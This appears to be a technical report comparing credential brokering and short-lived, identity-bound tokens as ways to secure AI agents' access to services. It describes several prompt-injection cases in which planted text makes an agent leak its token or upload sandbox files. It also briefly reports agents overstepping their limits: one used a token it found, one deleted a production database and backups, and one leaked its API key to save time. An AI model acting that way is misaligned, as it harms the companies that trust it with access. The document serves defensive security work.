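The engineer notices that the third command would break the shop's website, which still reads the `phone` column and saves new numbers there. It would also erase any numbers customers entered after the second command copied the rest. She asks the agent to remove the third command. The agent can propose it again once the website has switched to the new column and someone has copied over any numbers entered in the meantime. If the first two commands cause trouble, the team can delete the new column without losing anything.

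The agent never holds a credential that can change production, but the design has requirements that are easy to miss. The pipeline must apply exactly the version the engineer approved, or the agent could put the third command back after the review. The agent's repository token must not let it edit the pipeline or the approval rules. Many pipelines also run the tests in a proposed change before anyone reviews it. If those tests have access to the production password, code the agent wrote can read it.

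### Leaks, merged code and delay

Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from leaking data. In Willison's example of the summarized web page, the agent only had to read private data and send it somewhere. Reversibility doesn't help either, because nobody can take back data that a stranger has copied. To prevent leaks, the agencies would keep agents away from sensitive data, require a person's approval for outgoing network connections, and use software that looks for private information in what an agent sends out. The NCSC's August advice also recommends blocking an agent's network connections by default where possible. These measures would prevent many leaks, but they also rule out some of the work that companies most want done. For example, an agent without access to customer data can't find out which customers a faulty update charged twice.

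Another objection is that an agent can change production without a production password if it can merge code (add it to the main version of a program). Many companies automatically deploy whatever engineers merge. The agencies address this only in general terms. They would forbid agents to change their own privileges, and they want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones. They don't discuss automatic deployment, so a company might let an agent merge code and believe it was following the advice. Withholding that permission closes the gap if the reviewer actually reads the code. But a reviewer could easily miss one harmful line in a change of 2,000 lines, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading closely.

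The agencies have the weakest answer to the objection that human review is slow. They would have several agents approve a moderately risky action and require a person's approval as well for a high-stakes one. But if those agents run on the same model, the same injected text may fool all of them. The agencies also list system resets among the actions that may need a person's approval, and restarting a failing service in the middle of the night is a large part of what companies want from an incident-response agent. The agencies accept the delay for the sake of safety without weighing it against the harm from a longer outage.

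They also advise organizations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which suggests a better compromise. A company could let an agent return a service to its previous version without human approval, as long as the team had tested that this was safe, but still require approval to delete a table. This would recover some of the lost speed, but not in an outage where the only repair is irreversible.

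## The case for keeping secrets outside the agent

Advocates of brokering argue that agents should not hold credentials, because an attacker can talk an agent into revealing whatever it holds. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* states this as a rule: "if an agent can't be trusted with credentials, it shouldn't have them." Infisical sells software for storing secrets and makes its own broker, which uses credential injection. The broker adds the real credential to a request after the request has left the agent.

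An agent with a token in its environment can leak the token through an ordinary web request. In *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from ZenML, which makes tools for AI developers, a wiki page contains an instruction for the agent to fetch a URL that ends with the token, on an attacker's website. The attacker then reads the token in the site's access log.

Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that, with credential injection, an attacker who gets the agent to upload every file in the sandbox still has no key. Tuttle works at Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes. An agent can also give away a key without being attacked. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta imagines an agent that includes its API key in a request for help from another service to speed things up.

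A company could instead give the agent a narrowly scoped token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) rejects this as the main defense because it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and Claude keeps getting more capable. This objection is only partly convincing, since a read-only token can't write, however capable its holder is. But people often misjudge what a scope allows, and a capable model is more likely to find the uses they missed.

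Supporters of brokers also disagree about whether an agent should hold a short-lived token. Posta describes a draft that Kenneth Hartman published in March 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Hartman would normally give the agent a short-lived token that works only with a matching cryptographic key, and would use injection as a fallback. Posta, whose company sells a broker, thinks most companies should do the reverse, because GitHub and most other online services don't check for the matching key.

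### One request through Agent Vault

Infisical released Agent Vault, an open-source broker, in April 2026. An administrator stores the real credentials in it and lists the services that agents may use. The GitHub entry, for example, gives the address `api.github.com`, the credential to use there and how to attach it.

The administrator then sets the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable on the agent's machine. Most programs that make web requests already send their traffic through the server named in this variable. The administrator should also block every other route to the internet, since the agent could unset the variable.

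Suppose the agent wants to propose a code change on GitHub. In place of a GitHub token, its environment contains the placeholder `__github_token__`, so its request looks like this:

```
POST /repos/acme/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer __github_token__
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program connects to the broker instead of GitHub and presents a token that identifies the agent.
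2. The broker checks that token and finds the entry for `api.github.com` among the services this agent may use.
3. It decrypts the real GitHub token in memory and puts it where the placeholder was.
4. It opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, checks that it has reached the real GitHub, and forwards the request.
5. GitHub treats this as an ordinary request and answers it. The broker passes the response back to the agent.

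If injected text gets the agent to send the same header to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the placeholder. The broker has no entry for that server, so it never adds the real token.

The agent still holds one real secret, the token that identifies it to the broker. Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*, the documentation for a later version, explains that someone who steals this token can't use it to fetch any secret. They can only send requests to services the agent could already use, and only if they can reach the broker, which Infisical tells customers to keep on a private network. ZenML's similar design adds the real credential to any request to an approved host, whatever the request is for.

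Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates the swap with Claude Code and a test website that returns whatever it receives. The website returned the placeholder without the broker and the real credential with it. This shows that the swap works, but it also put the real credential in the response that Claude read. A broker can hide a secret from the agent only if the service that receives the secret doesn't send it back.

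### How a broker reads encrypted traffic

Web requests normally travel over HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a program and the server. An ordinary proxy can see which server the program is contacting but not the request itself, so it cannot find or change a header. A broker must therefore decrypt the request before it can edit the headers.

The broker can read and change the agent's encrypted requests because of how programs recognize servers. A server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular name, such as `api.github.com`. The program accepts the certificate if a certificate authority on its trusted list signed it. An administrator can create a new authority and add it to the list on the agent's machine. When the agent tries to reach GitHub, the broker makes a certificate for `api.github.com`, signs it with the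 new authority's key and presents it. The program accepts it and encrypts its request to the broker, which can read and change the request before encrypting it again for GitHub.

When attackers use this technique to spy on traffic, security professionals call it a man-in-the-middle attack. Here, the machine's owner has agreed to the interception. Engineers have long used similar proxies to debug their own programs, a comparison Infisical also makes.

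Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key could impersonate any website to the agent, so vendors limit what each key can do. Infisical keeps the main key on its own servers and gives each broker a certificate that expires after seven days. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a separate temporary authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would work against only one sandbox. Vercel also creates an authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

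A broker that decrypts traffic can read customer data as well as credentials. Vercel reduces this exposure by decrypting only the connections it needs to change. For other approved sites, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the broker reads the server's name, which programs send unencrypted at the start of a connection, and forwards the traffic without decrypting it.

### Placeholders, headers, Git remotes and tool proxies

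Agent Vault's placeholder works in whatever part of a request a service expects its key. This would have prevented Kenney and colleagues' failed call to the St. Louis Federal Reserve, which expects the key in the web address. The administrator also doesn't have to configure the broker for each service's login method. But the agent chooses where the placeholder goes. If a broker replaced it anywhere in a request to GitHub, injected text could make the agent write the placeholder in a public comment, and the broker would publish the real token there. A broker can prevent this by replacing the placeholder only where the service expects a credential.

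With header injection, the agent sends no credential, or a dummy one, and the broker sets the header itself. Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, all use this method in their sandboxes. It gives the agent no say in where the secret goes. In Vercel's version, the administrator attaches rules to a domain, and the first rule that fits a request applies. One of its examples amounts to this:

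```
api.example.com
  POST to a path starting with /v1/  ->  add the real API key
  any other request                  ->  refuse with error 403
```

The second rule is easy to forget. Without it, Vercel would still forward the other requests but leave out the key. That would protect the key, but the agent could still send data to the domain.

Cloudflare's rules are short JavaScript programs that run on every request. One of Cloudflare's examples selects a key based on which sandbox sent the request, and another blocks everything except GET requests, which normally only read data. A company can use such a program to impose limits that the service receiving the request doesn't offer.

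LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* explains how to use different keys for different parts of one service, such as one for uploading data and another for searching it. A rule for `/v1/*` also covers `/v10`, so an administrator could attach a key to more requests than intended. For tokens that change often, LangChain's proxy can fetch the headers to add from a company's own server. If that server fails or returns a malformed response, the proxy rejects the agent's request, according to Loganathan's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (2026).

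Anthropic runs agents for customers through a service called Managed Agents. In its original design, the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote shared one container, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", as Anthropic puts it. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the sandbox and made sure that code in the sandbox couldn't reach the tokens.

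For code stored in Git, a system for tracking changes to software, Anthropic attaches the credential to the repository. When a sandbox starts, the service uses the repository's access token to copy the code, then connects the token to the Git remote, the saved link to the shared copy. The agent can then use Git commands to fetch and send changes without handling the token. Git usually keeps a remote's address in a plain text file inside the repository, so code in the sandbox could read a token stored in that address. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that repository tokens are kept in a separate vault and that a proxy decrypts them on demand, which suggests that the file doesn't contain the token. This method suits agents because each token belongs to one repository, but it works only for resources that keep a standing connection like a Git remote.

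For other services, Anthropic uses a tool proxy. Claude calls a named tool through the Model Context Protocol, and the proxy receives the call with a token for that session. The proxy then fetches the matching OAuth token from the vault and contacts the service. Because the agent addresses its call to the proxy, nobody has to install a certificate to intercept it. However, a script the agent writes to contact the service directly would get no credential. Infisical built a gateway for the same protocol before Agent Vault, but according to its *Agent Vault* launch post, the company wanted something that would also work with command-line tools and ordinary code.

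A tool proxy can also act for individual users. Posta describes a gateway that stops an agent's first call to GitHub and returns a link. The user opens the link in a browser and approves access, and the gateway stores the resulting token under that user's name. Later calls from the user's agent carry that token, so the agent can't open repositories that the user can't.

### Signed requests, databases and SSH

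Some services never receive the secret, so a broker can't just put it in a header. Amazon's cloud is the most important example. The customer's program uses its secret key to calculate a signature from the contents of each request, and Amazon does the same calculation to check it. Changing a signed part of the request invalidates the signature.

A broker for Amazon's cloud must sign each request itself. LangChain puts fake Amazon keys in the sandbox so that Amazon's tools will start. The tools sign their requests with the fake keys, and the proxy replaces each signature with a real one. Instead of storing a permanent key, LangChain can take on a role in the customer's account and sign with temporary credentials. The agent can do anything that role permits. LangChain warns that an agent with a read-only view of some stored files may still be able to change them by calling Amazon's storage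 service directly, if the role allows it.

Google's cloud needs a different approach because a program there usually uses a private key file to obtain temporary tokens. LangChain's proxy keeps the file and adds a fresh token to each request. This works with Google's command-line tool, but many of Google's programming libraries fail when they can't find the file.

Databases are harder because they don't use web requests. A program that connects to PostgreSQL, a popular database, logs in through the database's own protocol, often by proving that it has the password without sending it. Vercel lets agents connect to approved PostgreSQL databases but doesn't apply credential rules to those connections, and LangChain passes such connections through unchanged. An agent that uses either product to query a password-protected database therefore needs the password in its sandbox, unless the company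 adds another kind of broker.

That broker has to log in to the database itself. Infisical offers one as part of its privileged access management product, which controls access to a company's most sensitive systems. A single command opens a port on the agent's machine, and the agent connects to it without a password. A gateway elsewhere holds the password, logs in to the database and relays queries and results. Sessions last an hour unless the customer sets another limit, and the company's usual approval rules apply. Infisical recommends this for one-time access, such as when an agent helps an engineer during an outage.

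SSH logins to remote servers cause a similar problem. The program logging in proves that it has a private key by signing data unique to that connection, so a broker can't copy the signature into a different connection. The broker must either connect to the server itself or sign on the agent's behalf. In July 2026 Infisical said in its documentation that its broker couldn't handle SSH and advised customers to use HTTPS with a token, which works for sending code to GitHub but not for logging in to most servers. By November, Infisical's *Agent Vault* product page listed both databases and SSH servers, but that page describes a newer product that reuses the old name and is still in preview.

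### Older tools that used secrets on someone's behalf

Engineers have used a simple credential broker called `ssh-agent`, which is unrelated to AI, since the 1990s. It holds an engineer's private keys in memory. When another program needs to log in to a server, it requests a signature from `ssh-agent` and never receives the key. To reach a second server from the first, the engineer can have the first server forward signature requests to `ssh-agent` on their laptop. An intruder who controls the first server can't copy the key but can request signatures for as long as the engineer stays connected, and credential brokers for AI agents have the same weakness.

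Privileged access management applied the idea to people. An engineer logs in to a gateway under their own name, and the gateway opens a session on a database or server with an administrator's password that the engineer never learns. The gateway can also record the session. Companies use these gateways partly so that they don't have to change every password when an engineer leaves.

Brokers for AI agents use most of this design, but they treat the program making the request as untrusted. `ssh-agent` protects a key from other machines but relies on the engineer's own programs being trustworthy. An AI agent may already be following a stranger's instructions when it asks for access. The newer brokers also cover far more services than `ssh-agent`, which works with only one protocol. Infisical designed Agent Vault to work with any HTTPS service without changes to the agent's tools.

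Keeping secrets outside the agent departs from recent practice. For the past decade, companies have kept secrets in a central vault and delivered them to the programs that needed them. Infisical, which built its business on such a vault, now argues that this approach suits programs that follow a fixed path but not agents, because someone can persuade an agent to use a secret in ways nobody planned.

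### Adoption in 2026

Several companies released credential brokers for agents within a few months. By April 2026, Vercel had added header injection to its sandboxes, and Anthropic had described its vault and proxies. Cloudflare announced its version on April 13 in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), and LangChain followed in May. In June, Anthropic named Notion, Rakuten, Sentry and Asana among its Managed Agents customers.

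Smaller and more specialized products use the method too. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that overwrites the login header of each request from a sandbox. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, adds stored secrets to HTTPS requests. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a version for Hermes Agent in which the sandbox gets meaningless tokens and the proxy exchanges them for real keys.

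In July, Infisical released a commercial successor to Agent Vault. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* reports that the open-source version had reached tens of thousands of installations and millions of agent runs. Infisical had also concluded that a broker shouldn't permanently store a company's secrets, so the new version fetched them from Infisical's main product.

Kong, a company that makes gateways for API traffic, made its Token Vault generally available in November. Mitchell (2026), in *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access*, explains that an agent first proves its identity, then Kong decides what the agent may reach and supplies the credential when it makes a request. Reza Shafii, a senior vice president at Kong, fairly describes the appeal when he says that companies need to "expand what agents can access without expanding the credentials those agents hold". But a company may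 then feel safe enough to give its agents wider access, which leaves them more to misuse.

Infisical sees the spread of brokering as evidence that several companies independently reached the same conclusion. They reached it within a short time, and at least one, Anthropic, changed a working product because of it. But most of these companies sell sandboxes or gateways to the same customers, so each had a reason to match the others. Their announcements show that brokering is practical and that customers want it, but don't include figures on how often it has prevented credential theft.

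### Delay, set-up and reliance on the broker

Brokering adds a stop to every request. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 300 calls one after another and the broker adds 20 milliseconds to each:

300 × 0.02 seconds = 6 seconds

A broker that adds 20 milliseconds to each call adds six seconds to a job of 300 calls. If the model takes three seconds to choose each call, the job already takes at least 15 minutes, so the delay hardly matters. It matters more when the agent writes a script that makes all 300 calls without waiting for the model between them. If each call normally takes a tenth of a second, the script takes 30 seconds without the broker and 36 with it. A broker on another continent might add 150 milliseconds per call, or 45 seconds in total.

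Infisical therefore advises customers to put the broker close to the agent but on a separate machine. Two containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, so an attacker who compromises the kernel can get into both. Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox, but each sandbox is a virtual machine, which makes escape harder. Cloudflare calls the added delay "extremely minimal" without giving a figure. According to Infisical's *Security & Architecture*, an agent's first request through the company's later broker is slightly slower, and the broker then uses the secrets it holds in memory instead of fetching them again.

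Set-up is probably a bigger burden on companies than delay. Each service needs its own entry, and some need several. GitHub's API and Git commands use different kinds of login header, so LangChain needs two rules for GitHub. GitHub's command-line tool also won't run without a token, so the administrator has to supply a fake one. Infisical offers more than 30 ready-made entries for common services, which should help with those but not with a company's internal services.

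Certificates cause further problems. Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and reject the broker's certificate until someone updates the list. If an agent starts a container inside its sandbox, the container doesn't inherit the broker's certificate, and Vercel's *System specifications* warns that the container's HTTPS requests will fail for sites where the firewall injects a credential. A program that accepts only one particular certificate for a service may not work with a broker at all.

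A set-up mistake can also produce a misleading error. If Infisical's broker lacks permission to read a secret, it forwards the request without the credential, and the service replies that the caller isn't authorized. An agent that sees this error might look for another key, much as the agent at Railway's customer used a token it had found. An administrator should therefore remove old keys from the agent's machine when installing a broker, since the agent could otherwise use them to bypass it.

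Because the agents share a broker, an administrator can replace a GitHub token once for all of them. Infisical's broker checks for changes every 60 seconds by default, so running agents start using the new token without a restart. But if the broker stops working, so does every request that needs a credential. Infisical lets customers run several copies, although these may briefly use different versions of a secret after a change. Extra copies won't help if an outage takes down the network they all use, and an agent whose job is to repair that outage would lose its access too. Engineers would need another way in, like the emergency keys that Google keeps offline.

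## The case for short-lived credentials tied to an agent's identity

Credential injection keeps secrets away from the agent, but the broker then has to handle every request. Some security specialists would instead let the agent hold a credential that would be of little use to a thief. The agent has its own identity, as an employee does, and uses it to get a token that covers one task and expires within minutes. The agent then contacts the service directly.

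*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out this design in detail. Kenneth Hartman teaches at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. His document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and that lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Hartman wrote it alone. As of late August 2026, no working group had adopted it, and the March version, due to expire on 30 September, was still the only one. Groups of companies have written separate drafts on parts of the same problem. Hartman reports no tests of the design, so the case for it rests on his reasoning and on the older standards it combines.

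### Proxy, minted token or wrapped key

Hartman compares three models. In the proxy model, the broker adds the real credential to each request, a technique called credential injection. In the minting model, the broker uses a long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived token with a narrower scope, and gives the agent that token. On GitHub, for example, the token might cover a single repository. In the wrapping model, the broker gives the agent the long-lived key itself and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends.

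| | Proxy | Minted token | Wrapped key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A temporary token | The real long-lived key |
| Added delay | On every request | Once per token | None |
| Suitable services | Any | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| How long a stolen credential works | Nothing to steal | Until it expires | Until revocation succeeds |
| Hartman's advice | Fallback | First choice | Last resort for old systems |

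Hartman accepts that a proxy isolates secrets best, but he prefers minting because a proxy can become a bottleneck, has to handle every service's request format, and cuts off all access if it fails. With minting, the broker's work ends once it has issued the token. The large cloud providers already issue temporary tokens this way on a massive scale.

His comparison is a little generous to minting. He lists it as having no single point of failure, but if tokens last 60 seconds and the broker stops issuing them, the agent loses access within a minute. He also writes in his overview that the agent "never holds real credentials", but with minting it does hold a real, temporary credential, which he later lists as a weakness.

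### Requesting a token

To get a token, the agent submits what Hartman calls a Task Request Envelope. His example is an agent that posts a weekly summary to a Slack channel. In simplified form, with an invented company, the envelope would look like this:

```
agent:          spiffe://shop.example/agent/maria/7f3a
service:        slack
action:         chat.postMessage
resource:       #engineering
justification:  weekly summary
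lifetime:       60 seconds
signature:      (made with the agent's identity key)
```

Hartman forbids the broker to consider an agent's justification when it decides on a request, because a compromised agent could write a very convincing one. The broker instead checks which agent is asking, whether company policy permits the action, and whether the request fits the agent's past behavior. Investigators can read the justification after an incident. A misleading justification could still influence any person who has to approve the request, because Hartman's design shows it to them, although he concludes that excluding it from the broker's decision removes the risk.

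The whole exchange has nine steps:

1. The agent fills in the envelope under its own identity.
2. It sends the envelope to the broker over an encrypted connection on which both sides prove who they are.
3. The broker checks the request against company policy and works out whether a person must approve it.
4. If the answer is yes, the part of the broker that made the decision sends a signed approval to a separate part that can reach the credentials.
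5. That part issues a token with the approved scope and lifetime. Nobody can renew it.
6. The agent receives the token, which works only in the context of this request.
7. The agent uses the token to contact Slack directly.
8. The token expires. To get another, the agent must prove its identity again.
9. The broker records the whole sequence in a log that it can't later alter.

In step 7, the agent's post doesn't go through the broker, so the broker can't check it against a policy that allows posting only to `#engineering`. If Slack's tokens can't be limited to one channel, the agent can post to others until its token expires. A proxy could enforce the limit because the message would pass through it.

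*Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman's article for SANS, describes an agent that reads performance metrics from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket and alerts the team on Slack. If the agent stored a key for each service, one prompt injection could give an attacker access to all four. Hartman says that with his broker, an attacker who strikes while the agent is reading metrics gets one read-only token that expires in under a minute. This is true if the attacker copies the token and leaves, but an attacker who still controls the agent can have it request the other three tokens. The broker will probably issue them, since those requests are part of the agent's normal job.

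The 60-second lifetime is also optimistic for this example. Credentials from Amazon's token service last at least 15 minutes, although a broker can attach a policy that denies requests after a chosen time. GitHub's equivalent tokens last an hour.

### Workload identity

An agent has to prove its identity before a broker will give it a token. If it used a password, the company would again have to store a long-lived secret with the agent. Workload identity avoids the password by identifying a program from where it runs and what it is.

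Hartman uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for naming programs and giving them identity documents, and SPIRE, software that issues those documents. When an agent starts on one of a shop's servers, SPIRE has already verified the server's identity, perhaps through the cloud provider. A SPIRE process on the server then uses the operating system to identify the program calling it and checks that program against a list of registered ones. If it finds a match, it gives the agent a certificate for a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/agent/maria/7f3a`, which identifies one session of Maria's agent.

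Hartman's certificates last an hour by default, while his tokens last 60 seconds. An attacker who steals a certificate and its private key, and can reach the broker, can therefore keep requesting new tokens until the certificate expires.

Workload identity also can't show whose instructions an agent is following. Like Hardy's compiler, an agent that has read injected text still has a clear identity. It is the same program on the same server, so SPIRE will identify it correctly and the broker will recognize it.

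### Acting as itself or for a user

Many agents use an employee's own token. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because a web page told it to. The customer database records a legitimate export by the employee. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) likewise says that logs look identical whether the user ran a script, an agent made its own decision or a thief stole the user's session. WorkOS sells login software, but anyone can check this claim against an ordinary OAuth token, which has no standard field for naming the agent as well as the user unless the issuer uses an extension.

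Token exchange, an OAuth extension published in January 2020, provides that place. The agent sends the authorization server Maria's token together with one that proves its own identity. The server returns a new token that names both of them:

```
sub:    maria@shop.example     (the user)
act:    refund-agent           (the agent acting for her)
scope:  orders:read
exp:    14:05
```

The orders service can now record that the refund agent read an order for Maria. It can also limit the agent to actions that satisfy three conditions at once:

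permitted actions = Maria's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions ∩ the token's scope

Even if Maria can change salaries, the refund agent can't do so on her behalf, because its own permissions don't include that. The authorization server decides what the new token allows, and the standard doesn't require it to apply this rule. If the refund agent passes the job to another agent, a further token can list both, but the standard requires services to treat earlier agents as information only. Darinor describes delegation chains as something "nobody enforces yet".

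An agent that responds to an alert at 3 a.m. has no user to act for, so it has to act as itself. Its log entries then clearly show who acted, but anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to use its permissions. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll could ask an agent that has access to it. Having the agent act for the user prevents this, but the agent can then use any of the user's access that nobody thought to exclude.

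A company can decide for each tool whether an agent acts with an employee's authority or under its own identity. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, makes this choice server by server. In his design, the agent makes one kind of query with the employee's authority and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate program sends email after someone approves the message.

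### Binding a token to a private key

A short-lived token is normally still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. Hartman prevents this with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key.

The agent creates a pair of keys and gives the broker the public one. The broker then issues a token that works only with the matching private key. For each request, the agent uses that key to sign a short statement of what it is asking for:

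```
GET /orders/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: DPoP 7fQ2-kd81.ZxT4
DPoP: (signed: GET, api.example.com/orders/1042, 14:04:10, no. 5531)
```

Someone who copies these lines from a log can't use them to request order 1043, because the signature covers the address of order 1042. They also can't repeat the original request for long, because the service rejects old statements and can reject a serial number it has already received.

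Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who takes both the token and the private key defeats DPoP's protection. That is quite likely if both are in the sandbox and injected text causes the agent to upload everything there. DPoP is more useful when the token leaks alone, as it might in an error message, or when a separate process or chip holds the key and only produces signatures. Even with the key held separately, a hijacked agent can still request signatures, a weakness `ssh-agent` has had for decades.

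The service must also check the signature. For services that don't, Hartman has a proxy check it and then add the real credential. Posta points out that GitHub and most other online services don't support DPoP. An agent that works mainly with such services would send most of its traffic through the proxy, losing the speed and simplicity that led Hartman to choose minting.

### Tokens that holders can only narrow

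Agents often pass work to other agents. To give a helper only part of its own access, an agent using token exchange must request a narrower token from the authorization server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting a server.

A macaroon is a list of restrictions followed by a signature. The service that issues it computes the signature with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the key. Each new restriction uses the previous signature as its key:

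```
s0 = HMAC(service's secret key, "token 881")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order 1042 only")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires at 14:05")
```

Suppose the orders service gives an agent the first restriction and `s1`, which let it read any order. To let a helper read just one order, the agent adds the last two restrictions, computes `s3`, and gives the helper the full list of restrictions but only `s3`. The helper can add more restrictions in the same way. It can't remove one, because it would need `s1` or `s2` and can't calculate either from `s3`. The service has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request meets every restriction.

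Macaroons suit agents well because a careful agent can give up access just before it reads something untrustworthy. But a service has to issue them and support each restriction, and few public services do. Hartman doesn't include them in his design. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point instead to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for narrowing authority as it passes along a chain of people and agents.

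### The Model Context Protocol and the standards bodies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for authorization. If an agent's software calls a protected MCP server without a token, the server rejects the request and identifies an authorization server that can issue one. The software then requests a token for that MCP server. The MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not forward the agent's token to another service. Without these rules, the operator of a weather tool could use a token received from an agent to access the company's customer database.

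The July 28, 2026 version refined this structure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six changes, covering discovery, validation and long-lived workflows. MCP also supports step-up authorization, in which an agent starts with a narrow scope and requests a broader one when a task needs it.

These rules cover only servers that agents reach over the web. A server on the user's own computer usually gets its credentials from environment variables. Hartman points out that MCP also doesn't govern how anyone stores OAuth credentials or decides which agents should receive them. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* warns that when each user has to approve each server, administrators lose track of which agents can reach which systems, and users who see constant prompts start approving them blindly. It proposes that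 the company's identity provider, the system that employees log in to, manage this access centrally.

A newer proposal, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), extends central control to agents that act as themselves. In this draft by engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto and Ping Identity, the platform that runs an agent issues a short-lived signed statement identifying the agent. The agent presents this to the service's authorization server, which applies its own policy to decide what token to issue, if any. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic began supporting the grant in beta products in December. Datadog and PostHog, which sell tools for monitoring software and its users, accept it in their MCP servers, and CVS Health uses it to connect its agents to internal MCP servers. That is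 more adoption than Hartman's draft is known to have, though both are still drafts.

The wider standards remain unsettled. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that existing workload identity and OAuth standards can cover agents without new protocols. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group spent September examining whether some of its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. She cautions that a proposal the group discusses is not yet a standard.

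In the United States, NIST is working on guidance for companies. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to test standards such as SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP on agents inside companies, leaving out agents from untrusted outside sources for now. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Booth, Fisher and colleagues also asked readers how a company can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

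In August, Fisher and Galluzzo recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. They also recommended short-lived, tightly scoped tokens and DPoP. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. This advice supports the main parts of Hartman's design, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should hold the token or leave it with a proxy.

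### How much an expiry time helps

Suppose a company replaces its keys every 90 days. A key is then usable for 7,776,000 seconds, while one of Hartman's tokens is usable for 60:

60 ÷ 7,776,000 = 1/129,600

The fraction is 1/8,640 with Amazon's 15-minute minimum and 1/2,160 with GitHub's one-hour tokens. All three are large improvements if the thief needs time. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to AI models. The attackers added code that collected credentials from the machines running it, and took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed data. Any 60-second tokens in that data would have expired long before anyone could sort through it.

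The harm doesn't fall by anything like the same factor when the theft and the misuse are both automated. An agent needed only nine seconds to delete the production database and backups that Kontsevoy mentioned. Imagine an attacker who steals a 60-second token at a random moment in its life and immediately runs an attack that takes nine seconds. The chance that enough time remains is:

(60 − 9) ÷ 60 = 85%

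Against a 90-day key, the same attacker would succeed almost every time. Cutting the credential's life by a factor of 129,600 lowers the chance of success by only 15 percentage points. The company could shorten the token's life to ten seconds, but then many of the agent's own tasks would fail.

An attacker could also copy data quickly. At 50 megabytes per second, one minute is enough to take 3 gigabytes, or three million one-kilobyte customer records. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends matching a credential's lifetime to its task, which is often minutes for an agent, but warns that alarms and rate limits designed for human activity may react too slowly. Hartman agrees that even a short-lived token can do significant damage, and recommends monitoring how agents use their tokens and being able to cut them off partway through.

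Expiry is a good defense against attackers who later find credentials in logs, repositories and stolen archives. The token's scope matters much more when an attacker is ready to act at once. A 60-second token with an administrator's permissions is still dangerous, but limiting it to reading one order makes it nearly harmless.

### Broad keys and slow revocation

A token can only be as narrow as the service allows. Some services offer only an API key that covers the whole account. Others offer scopes such as "read" and "write" but can't limit a token to one customer or one refund. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for something as specific as issuing a $40 refund on order 1042, but only if the service has implemented the extension.

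For services without short-lived tokens, Hartman recommends falling back on the proxy, which keeps the broad key and forwards only the requests that policy allows. He rightly discourages wrapping. If the scheduled revocation fails, the agent has a key that stays valid indefinitely. Revoking the key can also disrupt other programs that share it, and some services require a person to log in to a website to create the replacement.

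Even services that issue good tokens can be slow to revoke them. Many tokens carry a signature that a service can verify without contacting the issuer to check that the token is still valid. Other services do contact the issuer but cache the result to save time, which is the shortcut that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. A network failure can also prevent a revocation from reaching a service.

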